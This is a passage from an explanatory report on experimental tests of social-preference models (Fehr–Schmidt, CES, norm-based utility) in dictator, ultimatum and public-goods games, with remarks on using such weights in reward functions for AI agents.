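| Sum of decider's gaps | 11 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Chosen by | 27% | 20% | 53% | 60% | 7% | 33% |

In the rich game, A has the highest total and the smallest gaps between the decider and the others, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts A for any positive guilt weight. But just over half the students chose C, which gives the poorest person 2 more marks than A and another person 6 fewer. A spiteful decider would also choose C, but nine of the ten students who mentioned fairness in the questionnaire chose it.

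The Fehr–Schmidt measure of inequality leaves out the gap between the other two people, though. With that gap included, C is the most equal option, with gaps summing to 16 compared with 20 in A. The rich game is therefore evidence against a self-centered measure of inequality, but someone who dislikes inequality across the whole group could well have chosen C.

The poor game avoids this ambiguity. The lowest payoff is the same in every allocation, A has the highest total, and C is the most equal by either measure. The decider gets less than both of the others, so the choice depends on the sign of the envy weight α. Three fifths of the students chose as if α were negative and a third as if it were positive, a split that a pooled σ near zero would hide.

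In another treatment, the formula's choice depends on its weights. The decider always receives 8 and can give the other two people 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. The first option gives both of them the most. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average weights, inequality lowers the decider's utility by 2.4 in the first option and 1.6 in the last, so the formula selects the last, which is the worst for both of the others. With Charness and Rabin's weights, the reductions are 0.7 and 1.5, so the formula selects the first. Of 30 students, 21 chose the first option and one chose the last. In a variant where the first option paid the decider 2 marks less than the last, 23 of 30 still chose the first.

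The assumption that α is at least as large as β fails in this treatment. Engelmann and Strobel acknowledge that the formula can accommodate the popular choice without that restriction. A designer who uses the published averages in a reward function would reintroduce it, and could produce an agent that makes two people poorer to be less far behind one of them.

Engelmann and Strobel also pooled the treatments in a logit model. An extra mark of total payoff raised the odds of choosing an option by 23%, an extra mark for the poorest person raised them by 49%, and the two Fehr–Schmidt terms had no significant effect. When they left the lowest payoff out of the model, the Fehr–Schmidt measure of inequality became highly significant. They concluded that inequity aversion had seemed to explain choices in some of their games because it happened to favor the poor.

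The result for total payoff is less secure, for an arithmetical reason. For three people,

total payoff = 3 × own payoff + gaps to richer people − gaps to poorer people

so a taste for total payoff is already expressible in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, as a lower α and (unless β is above two thirds) a higher β. A regression cannot estimate separate effects for all four quantities, and the researcher has to drop one. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, reported that the choice decides the outcome. Dropping own payoff makes the inequality terms insignificant, as Engelmann and Strobel found, while dropping the guilt term makes total payoff insignificant.

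In groups of three or more, no combination of the other terms can reproduce the lowest payoff. If an agent is supposed to look after the worst-off member of a group, its reward therefore needs a separate term for that payoff.

### Economists and everyone else

Fehr and colleagues, whose paper was published as a comment in 2006, also objected that the Berlin subjects were students of economics and business, who had chosen a field in which a larger total counts as an improvement. Fehr and colleagues ran the poor game again with several groups in Munich and Zurich.

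| Group | Number | Highest total (A) | Middle (B) | Most equal (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics and business | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Munich, economics and business | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Zurich, economics and business | 58 | 54% | 16% | 31% |
| Munich, other students | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Zurich, other students | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Zurich, other students and bank employees | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

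The majority choice reversed. Across all the data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the equal option, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to do so. Political views, measured by a left–right scale and votes in the last election, made no detectable difference.

Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, replied that the Berlin students were in their second or third week of classes, so economics teaching could hardly have influenced them. However, students who choose economics may already differ from other people. Engelmann and Strobel's better argument is that the Berkeley participants in Charness and Rabin's experiment were not economics students, yet their choices still supported the social-welfare model. In one game run at both Barcelona and Berkeley, participants chose between (400, 400) and (750,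 375). In Barcelona, where most participants studied economics or business, 48% gave up 25 to raise the other player's payoff by 350, compared with 50% in Berkeley.

They also cite an experiment by Linda Kamas and Anne Preston, who found a similar difference between fields of study but attributed it mostly to gender. In their experiment, 38% of women and 10% of men chose consistently with inequity aversion. Gender cannot explain the 25-point gap that Fehr and colleagues estimated, because that estimate already controls for it.

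The poor game suggests that whether people prefer equality or a larger total depends on who the subjects are, so it does not give designers a single weight for total payoff. The evidence on the lowest payoff has not been tested in the same way. Fehr and colleagues repeated only the poor game and one other, in which equality and the lowest payoff favor the same option. The results of the rich game still come from 30 economics and business students.

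Later experiments suggest that a term for the lowest payoff alone is too crude. Engelmann and Strobel describe games with four or more players in which raising the lowest payoff, or the total, greatly reduced the second-poorest person's payoff, and few people were willing to do it. Weights that decline gradually from the poorest person to the richest would fit these choices better.

Choices also depend on which options are offered. None of the Berlin treatments included a perfectly equal division, which seems to have a special appeal, so they may understate the taste for equality. Engelmann and Strobel mention a 1986 experiment in which 76% of dictators chose to split $20 equally when the only alternative was to keep $18. In Charness and Rabin's data, only 22% chose (400, 400) over (0, 800). In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the guilt weight above which a dictator shares is the same in both games,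 so one distribution of guilt weights cannot produce both results.

The order of tasks may also affect people's choices. When Fehr and colleagues had some economists play an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the highest total in the poor game fell by 15 percentage points. They suspected that bargaining had taught people to see one another as opponents. In 2005, Martin von der Twer repeated the test with three different opening games and found no such drop.

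### Varying the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 subjects divide tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied how many points a token was worth to each of them. Subjects could choose any split, whereas a menu of two or three options reveals only which side of a threshold a person falls on. In one problem, each of 60 tokens was worth 2 points to the subject and 1 to the partner, so the subject gave up two points for each point the partner received. In another, the values were reversed, and the subject gave up half a point for each point the partner received. Most subjects faced eight such problems, and the last group faced eleven.

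Before fitting a formula, researchers can test whether any stable utility function could explain a person's choices. When someone picks one outcome over another that was within their budget, the choice reveals a preference for the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles in these preferences. If a chain of choices ranks one outcome above another, the person must never pick the second when they could have had the first with tokens to spare. Choices are consistent with some well-behaved utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP.

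Suppose a subject has 40 tokens, worth 3 points each if kept and 1 if passed to a partner, and passes 38 of them. The subject gets 6 points and the partner 38. When the values are reversed, the same subject passes only 2, getting 38 points while the partner gets 6. In each problem, the subject could have had the outcome chosen in the other by using fewer than 19 of the 40 tokens. No stable preference that values both payoffs could lead someone to pass nearly all the tokens when they are worth more kept and hardly any when they are worth more passed.

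Eighteen of the 176 subjects violated a revealed-preference axiom, and only three did so by more than a trivial margin. By comparison, 78% of simulated subjects who chose at random violated the axioms when given eight budgets, and 95% did when given eleven. Almost everyone's giving was therefore consistent, but a perfectly selfish person would also pass this test, as would someone who always divided equally. Passing shows that some formula fits each person's choices in this task, but not that the same formula fits everyone or would hold in another game.

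### Separating selfishness from the taste for equality

A common choice for these data is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

U = [a × (own payoff)^r + (1 − a) × (other's payoff)^r]^(1/r)

The parameter a is the weight on oneself. The parameter r, which is at most 1, sets the trade-off between total payoff and equality. At r = 1 the function is a weighted sum, and with a = ½ the person simply maximizes the total. As r falls toward minus infinity, only the lower of the two payoffs matters. If p is the price of giving, the best choice satisfies

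own payoff / other's payoff = [a × p / (1 − a)]^(1/(1 − r))

Two people with different values of r and a can make the same choice in the ordinary dictator game, where p = 1. In this example, each has 60 tokens and passes 12. The first has r = 0.5 and a = 0.67. At a price of one half, the right-hand side is (2 × ½)² = 1, so this person passes 20 tokens, which gives both people 40 points. At a price of 2, the right-hand side is 16, and the person passes fewer than 7 tokens. The second person has r = −1 and a = 0.94, and passes more tokens when the price of giving is higher so that the partner does not fall too far behind.

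| | Price 2 | Price 1 | Price ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, r = 0.5 | 6.7 | 12 | 20 |
| CES, r = −1 | 15.7 | 12 | 9.0 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, β = 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average of Andreoni and Miller's subjects | 12.7 | 14.6 | 19.4 |

An experiment that used only the ordinary dictator game could not distinguish the first two people. The weight on self, *a*, is also hard to interpret alone, since 0.67 and 0.94 produce the same gift when paired with different values of *r*. Anyone who reuses an estimate of *a* therefore also needs the *r* estimated with it.

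The third row uses Charness and Rabin's guilt weight. A Fehr–Schmidt giver keeps everything unless β exceeds p/(1 + p), and then gives enough to equalize payoffs. The CES function allows gifts of any size and lets them change smoothly with the price. An experiment by James Cox, which Engelmann and Strobel describe, also favors a curved function. Dictators and recipients both started with $10, and the experimenter tripled whatever the dictator sent. Sending money left the dictator with less than the recipient, which no inequity-averse person would choose, yet 63% sent some. A linear concern for total payoff would lead people to send everything or nothing, but only 13% sent everything.

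On average, Andreoni and Miller's subjects passed more tokens when the recipient gained more from each token relative to what the giver lost, as someone with a positive r would, but individuals differed widely. Forty subjects kept everything in every problem, 25 always equalized payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Assigning everyone else to the nearest of these three patterns classes 47% of all subjects as selfish, 30% as equalizers and 22% as maximizers of total payoff. Maximizing the sum of both players' points, which Tennant and colleagues used as a moral reward, matches the exact behavior of 6% of the subjects.

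In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had subjects choose points on a computer graph. This gave them many more choices per person, enough to estimate each person's preferences separately. Most people's choices were again consistent. Their preferences ranged from utilitarian, where only the total matters, to Rawlsian, where only the lowest payoff does, to perfectly selfish. According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, 26% of subjects were perfectly selfish when there was one recipient and 37% when there were two. Of the 65 people who had two recipients, three gave everyone's payoff equal weight and one cared only about the lowest. A clear majority of the estimated functions gave more weight to increasing the total than to reducing inequality.

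The same people made similar trade-offs between equality and total payoff whether they were dividing payoffs between themselves and others or only among others. This supports using one value of r for both cases and suggests that people apply a general view about distribution and add a bias toward themselves.

These percentages may overstate selfishness because each subject received money both as a dictator and as somebody else's recipient. Engelmann and Strobel note that a person who wants equal earnings but expects to receive little from others has a reason to keep more.

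The CES function also rises with both payoffs, so it cannot describe anyone who would pay to make another person poorer. Andreoni and Miller checked for such people in their last session, which had fewer than 40 subjects. They fixed the division of tokens, for example 10 for the subject and 130 for the partner, and let the subject choose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value reduces both players' payoffs but also shrinks the gap between them. Twenty-three percent of the subjects showed they were willing to do this, though a few lowered the value even when the division was equal, which looks like error.

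In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a subject who has 10 tokens while the other person has 130 would set the tokens' value to zero whenever α is above 1/12, as it is for 70% of the population in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper. Only one subject in the experiment ever set a value to zero. The others who disliked the gap lowered the value but kept it above zero, which neither the CES function nor a linear envy term can reproduce.

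## The same subjects in four games

Andreoni and Miller found that most people give consistently across versions of one dictator game. If the weights in a social utility function describe a person and not just a task, they should predict that person's choices in a different game. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured each subject's envy and guilt weights in two games and used them to predict the same subject's other decisions (*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, 2011).

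The 72 participants were recruited at Royal Holloway, University of London, and none were economists. Each person played an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, once each and in every role that involved a decision. They learned what the others had done only at the end, when a random draw decided which game would count for payment.

### Two weights for each person

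In the ultimatum game, each subject accepted or rejected every whole-pound offer from a £20 pie. Solving the model's acceptance threshold for α gives the envy weight of a responder who is indifferent to an offer of £s:

α = s / (20 − 2s)

Someone who rejects £5 but accepts £6 is indifferent somewhere in between. Taking the midpoint, £5.50, gives an envy weight of 0.61.

An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, so Blanco and colleagues designed one that locates it more precisely. Subjects made 21 choices between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal split of £x each, with x running from 0 to 20. Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β and the equal split is worth x, so a person who is indifferent has

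β = 1 − x/20

Someone who first prefers the equal split at £11 each has a guilt weight of about 0.475.

Eleven subjects switched back and forth, so their choices implied no single weight, and Blanco and colleagues analyzed the other 61. Nunnari and Pozzi give the mean weights as 1.18 for envy and 0.47 for guilt. The envy mean is uncertain because eight subjects rejected every offer below an equal split, which shows only that their envy weight, α, was at least 4.5. Each was assigned exactly 4.5, and these eight values account for half of the mean.

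The distribution of envy weights was similar to the one Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, but the guilt weights were higher, with 56% of subjects at 0.5 or above compared with the assumed 40%. The two weights were uncorrelated (r = −0.03), and 23 of the 61 subjects had a higher guilt weight than envy weight, which the 1999 model rules out.

Blanco and colleagues also fitted a representative agent to the decisions from all four games. The estimates were α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, both clearly above zero and close to the 1999 averages. But choice noise was high, because a single term, λ, had to account for all the differences between people. With payoffs in pounds, the estimate of λ = 13.16 means that someone choosing between two options would take the one worth £5 more only 59% of the time.

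### Right totals, wrong people

In the public goods game, two players each had £10, and every pound contributed paid each of them 70p. Contributing a pound therefore costs the giver 30p and reduces the giver's lead over the other player by £1, which is worthwhile only if β is above 0.3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned £14 each if both cooperated and £10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned £17 and the other player £7. A second mover facing a cooperator should cooperate if 14 > 17 − 10β, which again requires β above 0.3. A first mover who cooperates risks ending up £10 behind, so the decision depends on envy. If first movers know how guilt weights are distributed, those with α below 0.52 should cooperate. In the ultimatum game, proposers with β above 0.5 should offer half.

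| Decision | Number the model predicts | Actual number | Rate among the people it picks | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate as second mover, after cooperation | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

The first row leaves out two subjects who offered more than half. In the first three rows, the predicted totals do not differ significantly from the actual ones. The rates in the last two columns do not differ significantly either, so the model predicts about how many subjects belong to each group but little or nothing about which ones. In the last row, the model predicts far too much cooperation, but people with a high guilt weight did cooperate more than twice as often as the others, a difference on the edge of statistical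 significance (p = 0.055). After a defection, 57 of 61 second movers defected, which both the model and pure selfishness predict.

A model can correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will contribute even if its predictions about which people will contribute are worthless.

| Relation between weights and behavior | Contribute, of the 40 predicted to | Contribute, of the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
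| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| None | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Reversed | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Comparing totals cannot distinguish these three cases. In the second case, the model's predictions are correct for 52 people, but predicting that nobody contributes would be correct for 60.

Similarly, in the experiment, the guilt weight classified 35 of the 61 second movers correctly, while assuming that everyone defects would have classified 38. So even where the weights carried information about individuals, the model's cut-off was in the wrong place to use it.

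The matching totals are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 61 subjects, the test does not reject a prediction of 30 first-mover cooperators even though only 21 cooperated. The public goods prediction gives only a minimum number of non-contributors, and it comes close to the actual number only if nearly everyone with a β above 0.3 is optimistic about their partner. The model predicts that nobody would contribute if subjects knew the true distribution of both weights, but 44 subjects contributed.

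### Why the weights did not carry over

Each weight is estimated from one switching point, and a person might switch at a different point on another day. Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by “revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium”*, asked 152 people three times in one session how much they would contribute in response to each possible contribution by a partner. The answers of 57% varied by more than the equivalent of one €3 step in one of the three rounds. Noise like this shrinks measured correlations. If half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.26 would show up as 0.13, the correlation Blanco and colleagues found between the guilt weight and contributions.

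Noise is unlikely to be the only explanation, because other pairs of decisions in the same session were much more closely related. Second movers who returned cooperation also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), contributed more to the public good (0.41) and cooperated more as first movers (0.43). Subjects were fairly consistent across these decisions, but the two weights do not describe that consistency.

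Reciprocity could explain why second moves were related to offers and contributions while the guilt weight was not. The guilt weight comes from the modified dictator game, where the chooser has nothing to reciprocate, whereas a second mover is responding to a kind act. But reciprocity should make second movers kinder to a cooperator than their guilt weight predicts, and they were much less kind than predicted. Reciprocity also doesn't explain why the envy weight failed to predict contributions or first moves, since that weight comes from a game where people can retaliate.

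Offers, contributions and first moves also depend on what a player expects others to do. The second move after cooperation is the only decision that does not, and the only one the weights helped predict. People tend to expect others to behave as they do, so someone who would return cooperation expects to have it returned. This would explain why first and second moves are correlated.

But some of the failures do not depend on beliefs. Under the model, a person with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing, whatever they expect from their partner, but 13 of the 20 such people contributed. A proposer with a β above 0.5 should offer half, even to a responder who would accept less, but 15 of the 33 such proposers offered less than half.

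Blanco and colleagues' explanation is that different games bring out different motives, and that having one of these motives does little to predict whether a person has the others. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can reproduce the behavior each motive produces, so it can fit each game separately. A nonlinear version of the formula would not help much, because most of their tests use only the ranking of subjects, which would stay the same.

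This account seems the most plausible but also the hardest to refute, because a new motive can explain any failed prediction after the fact. About a third of the subjects followed a recognizable pattern. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their endowment, and eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people had a norm of conditional cooperation in mind, which they either followed or broke. The envy weight does not capture this pattern. People who cooperate when moving first should have low envy, but the nine cooperators had, if anything, more envy than the rest.

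### When measured preferences do predict

Wolff did not use a utility function. He treated people's stated responses to each possible contribution as their preferences, and looked for pairs of contributions in which each player's amount is their stated response to the other's. Two people who always match their partner could settle on any equal amount, and Wolff assumed that they would pick the highest. Someone who always matches contributes nothing when paired with a person who never contributes.

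He used responses collected for an earlier paper to predict how often people would choose each of six contribution levels in eight data sets, including Blanco and colleagues'. His predictions for their data missed by about 10 percentage points per level, compared with 26 for the 1999 Fehr–Schmidt distribution and 32 for a model that assumed pure selfishness.

That also compares totals, so his individual-level results are more informative. Before contributing, participants saw their partner's stated response to each amount.

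| Model | Contributions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Mutual responses | 51% |
| Fehr–Schmidt, with each person's own estimated weights | 41% |
| Pure selfishness | 41% |
| Arifovic–Ledyard | 29% |

Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The Fehr–Schmidt weights, which Wolff estimated from each person's dictator choices, predicted no better than selfishness alone, much as in the London experiment. The last model, which combines a taste for total payoff with a dislike of being behind the group average, was the worst at predicting individuals, although it had predicted group totals better than the 1999 Fehr–Schmidt distribution in seven of the eight data sets.

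Wolff's method was most accurate, at 65%, among people whose answers were stable and who trusted other people's answers to be stable. The assumption of pure selfishness was also most accurate in that group, at 57%, so the method's lead was no larger than usual. The prediction task was also close to the measurement task, with the same public good and the same payoffs.

Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) studied 650 people from the general Danish population in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*. They measured both weights with 14 choices between 50 kroner for each person and an unequal split. The chooser was ahead in half of the unequal splits and behind in the other half. The other person made no move, so reciprocity could not affect the answers.

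In their trust game, the second mover could take 90 kroner and leave the first mover 20, or take 40 and leave 80. Someone with no envy would need a guilt weight above 0.71 to choose the second option. People whose weights favored it chose it 23 percentage points more often than the others. Weights on others' payoffs also predicted contributions in a public goods game the same people had played more than a year earlier. Hedegaard and colleagues conclude that preferences over distributions have a stable component and predict behavior better than any of 21 other characteristics, including age, income, IQ and personality.

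The effects are small, though. The formula correctly predicted the choices of 73% of second movers, but the regression results imply that about three quarters of them made the same choice, so always predicting that choice would have been about as accurate. In the public goods game, the formula predicted 22% of contributions exactly. The two measured preferences explained 4% of the variation in contributions. Adding what people expected others to contribute raised this to 60%, although some people may have based those expectations on their own plans.

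The Danish and London results therefore conflict less than the two papers' conclusions do. Explaining 4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. In a sample of 61, an observed correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. An experiment with 61 people could easily miss a modest link between preferences and behavior that would be easy to detect with 650. Both experiments also found that guilt predicts what second movers do.

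Other studies suggest that the weights predict behavior better when people know what they are responding to. Hedegaard and colleagues summarize Teyssier's *Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games* (2009) as finding that inequity aversion explained contributions when people moved in sequence but not when they moved simultaneously. In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) asked subjects for a contribution in response to each amount a partner might give, so they didn't have to guess the partner's contribution. Inequality aversion and concern for the lowest payoff were among the best predictors of those responses. *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games* reports an experiment that paired subjects by their measured preferences. Fair-minded pairs contributed more only when they had information about each other.

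How well measured preferences predict behavior also depends on the task used to measure them. Hedegaard and colleagues found that giving in a standard dictator game did not predict behavior in either of their games, but the same people's choices in price lists predicted behavior in both.

### Testing an agent choice by choice

A language-model agent trained on a moral reward can also match the human average without weighing payoffs as its designer intended. An agent that cooperates in 38% of prisoner's dilemmas, the rate among Blanco and colleagues' second movers, might be weighing the two payoffs as intended, cooperating at random, or reacting to the wording of the prompt.

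A better test is to change the payoffs and check each choice against the formula. With a guilt weight of 0.33, an agent in the London game should return cooperation when defecting would pay £17 to itself and £7 to the other player, because defecting is then worth 13.7 and cooperating is worth 14. If defecting pays the agent £18 instead, it is worth about 14.4, and the agent should defect. The tester can then use the weight that best fits these choices to predict what the agent does in a game with a different structure. Those predictions should be more accurate than a constant guess, which the Fehr–Schmidt weights failed to achieve for second movers in London.

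## Dictator games with an option to take

Weights estimated in one game often poorly predict the same person's choices in another. Much smaller changes can also alter what people do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) kept the dictator game but gave the dictator more options.

List recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5. In the baseline treatment, dictators could pass any part of the extra $5 to a recipient. A second treatment added the option to take $1 from the recipient, and a third let dictators take up to $5. The last treatment offered the same options as the third, but dictators had earned their $10 and recipients their $5 by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Each dictator took part in only one treatment.

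| Treatment | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

Letting dictators take $1 from the recipient halved the share who gave. When dictators could take $5, almost none gave, and more than half took most or all of the recipient's money. When participants had earned their money, two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

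Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, published in 2008. In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and they were again less willing to give when they could also take. *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2013) reanalyzed a large collection of dictator games and found the same effect. The original analysis of those games had reported no significant effect, which Zhang and Ortmann attributed to how it coded the option to take.

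### What a payoff formula allows

In List's games, a dictator who transfers nothing ends with $10 and the recipient with $5. Giving $2.50 leaves both with $7.50. The Fehr–Schmidt formula scores the outcomes as follows:

| Action | Final payoffs (dictator, recipient) | Utility | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | 7.50, 7.50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Give nothing | 10, 5 | 10 − 5β | 8.0 | 7.0 |
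| Take $1 | 11, 4 | 11 − 7β | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Take $5 | 15, 0 | 15 − 15β | 9.0 | 6.0 |

Suppose a dictator gives $2.50 in the baseline but nothing when taking $1 is also possible. The first choice requires β to be at least 0.5, and the second requires it to be at most 0.5. The envy weight α has no effect because the dictator never has less than the recipient. Only β = 0.5 fits both choices, and at that value all four actions are worth 7.5, so the formula can't predict which one the dictator will choose.

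Any other formula in which utility depends only on final payoffs has the same problem, because it gives an outcome the same score whatever else is on offer. Under such a formula, the dictator may choose a newly added option, but adding it can't make them switch from one old option to another.

List's dictators each made one choice, so the test compares groups. The Fehr–Schmidt, ERC and CES formulas all imply that utility falls steadily on either side of a person's preferred transfer. Someone who would rather give $1 than nothing must therefore prefer giving nothing to taking $1. Adding the option to take should not have changed the share of dictators who gave, which was 71% in the baseline, or the amounts they gave. Only the other 29% might have taken. Instead, the share of givers fell to 35%.

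The formulas don't fit these results even with choice noise. Under the logit rule, a new option draws choices from the old ones in proportion to how often each was chosen, so the share of givers among dictators who don't take should stay at 71%. It should even rise, since those who take the dollar are presumably less generous. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, 16 gave and 20 did neither, so the share of givers among those who didn't take is 44%. With so few dictators, this difference is only borderline statistically significant, but the fall in giving across the whole group is clear.

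Andreoni and Miller's subjects could give but not take. Almost all of them made choices that fitted some stable utility function, but this consistency doesn't show what they would have done if they could also have taken.

### Taking instead of giving

In a taking game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final payoffs are the same as in an ordinary dictator game, so a formula based only on those payoffs predicts the same division in both. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) combined 39 studies covering 7,262 decisions and left out experiments like List's because those experiments change which outcomes are possible.

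Dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money in taking games and gave 27.5% in the matching giving games. The difference is 0.26 standard deviations. If the amounts were normally distributed, there would be about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen dictator in a taking game left the recipient more than a randomly chosen dictator in a giving game gave.

The average effect is small, but Flage found no sign of publication bias, and a method less sensitive to such bias gave the same estimate. Fourteen studies reported more generosity in the taking game, 3 reported less, and 16 found no significant difference. About 70% of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between experiments.

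The estimated effect is only 0.15 standard deviations, or perhaps 5% of the money being divided, with an ordinary recipient, normal stakes and unearned money. It is much larger when the players have earned their endowments and larger when the recipient is a charity, but few of the comparisons involved earned endowments or charities.

Recipients do better here and worse in List's experiment, but both results would follow if people think taking is worse than failing to give. Dictators would then hold back when they must take to get ahead, and giving nothing would seem comparatively good when they could have taken. Flage also describes a 2018 experiment by Korenok and colleagues in which dictators could choose which game to play. Most chose the giving game, and they were willing to give up a substantial part of their endowment to avoid the taking game, even though both games offered the same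 payoffs.

### Adding a rating of the action

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed that people care about money and about how socially appropriate their action is:

u(a) = m × own payoff + γ × N(a)

N(a) is the appropriateness of action a, from −1 to 1, and γ is the weight the person puts on it. The weight on money is m (β in the original, but this report uses β for guilt). The other person's payoff isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it affects how appropriate people consider the action.

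A term like this could explain any choice if researchers inferred N from the choices themselves, so Krupka and Weber measured N separately. They asked 199 people who never played the games to rate every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly drawn action matched the most common one in their session. The bonus gave them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

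In half of the design, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing, as in an ordinary dictator game. In the other half, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both games offered the same final payoffs, but the ratings differed. A final split of $8 for the dictator and $2 for the recipient was rated −0.44 when the dictator had given $2 and −0.67 when the dictator had taken $3. An equal split was rated about 0.9 in both games.

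Raters overwhelmingly rated the equal split as the most appropriate action, although most dictators don't choose it, which suggests that raters weren't simply reporting what they expected dictators to do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, also found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings, so the measure doesn't seem to depend on the rater's financial stake.

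Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people play one of the two games as dictators. The best-fitting weights were m = 0.656 per dollar and γ = 1.858. Moving from the bottom of the appropriateness scale to the top is therefore worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or $5.66. The table compares the actual choices with the probabilities that the logit rule gives for these weights and the published ratings.

| Recipient ends with | Giving game: predicted | Giving game: actual | Give-or-take game: predicted | Give-or-take game: actual |
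|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

A payoff formula would predict the same distribution in both games. The norm formula correctly predicts more equal splits and fewer small gifts in the second game, but the predicted changes are less than half as large as the actual ones. Krupka and Weber's statement that norms "almost entirely" explain such changes is therefore too strong for their experiment. However, the actual changes are uncertain because each game had only about 50 dictators.

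The ratings also help to explain List's results. Giving nothing scored −0.75 when dictators could only give, but −0.26 when they could also take $1. The rating of an equal split of the extra $5 hardly changed. With the weights Krupka and Weber estimated from List's data, the change in ratings makes the odds of giving nothing rather than splitting equally about 2.6 times as high. In List's experiment, the odds of giving nothing rather than something roughly tripled.

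A stricter test uses weights from one experiment to predict another. The weights estimated from Krupka and Weber's own dictators correctly predicted the direction of the changes in List's data, but they predicted too much fair behavior overall. List's dictators would pay only $2.67 to move from the bottom of the scale to the top, less than half of the $5.66 that Krupka and Weber's would pay. But List's dictators were dividing $5 instead of $10, so the two amounts are similar shares of the money at stake, 53% and 57%. Anyone who reuses γ would have to rescale it to the stakes, and two stake sizes are not enough to show whether that rule holds for larger ones.

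All of these tests compare groups. Blanco and colleagues' experiment showed that a formula can get group totals right while predicting individuals badly. Krupka and Weber did not test whether the people who care most about norms in one game are also those who follow them in another.

### How much the payoff models can absorb

Defenders of payoff-based models can reply that listing "take $5" among the permitted moves suggests to the dictator that all the money is available, and a dictator who believes this may consider a different division fair. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that equality is the fair outcome only for strangers who enter the experiment as equals. On this view, the option to take changes the reference point but not α or β.

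List's last two treatments offered the same options and payoffs, but the median dictator took $4.50 when the money was unearned and nothing when it was earned. A model can explain this difference without changing the guilt weight if people consider it fair to keep what they earned.

The option to take $1 fits less well, at least if the fair transfer is the midpoint of the permitted range. Adding that option moves the midpoint only from $2.50 to $2.00, so dictators should have given slightly less, but half of them stopped giving. Another reference point might fit better, but a researcher who infers it from the choices can fit almost any result. Measuring it independently requires asking people what they consider fair in each situation, much as Krupka and Weber did.

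A moving reference point is even less able to explain an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, which Krupka and Weber reanalyzed. Dictators could divide $10 as usual or leave the game with the $10, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned there had been a game. Leaving produced the same payoffs as staying and keeping everything, so anyone who preferred sharing to keeping everything should also have preferred sharing to leaving. Most dictators left, and average sharing fell by about half.

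Raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying and keeping the $10 at −0.82. Their ratings of the ordinary divisions hardly changed when leaving was possible, which is evidence against a general shift in what people consider fair. A defender of the payoff-based model could add the recipient's disappointment to the formula, but then utility would no longer depend on payoffs alone.

If the models were meant only for one fixed context, much of the evidence would still hold. In Andreoni and Miller's data, prices affect giving, and people differ in how they respond to them. But the models' main attraction was that they explained different games with one set of preferences. Fehr and Charness describe the original puzzle as explaining both fair and selfish behavior "without arbitrarily assuming that individuals' preferences are different across experiments". They also list the relationship between social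 norms and social preferences as an open question.

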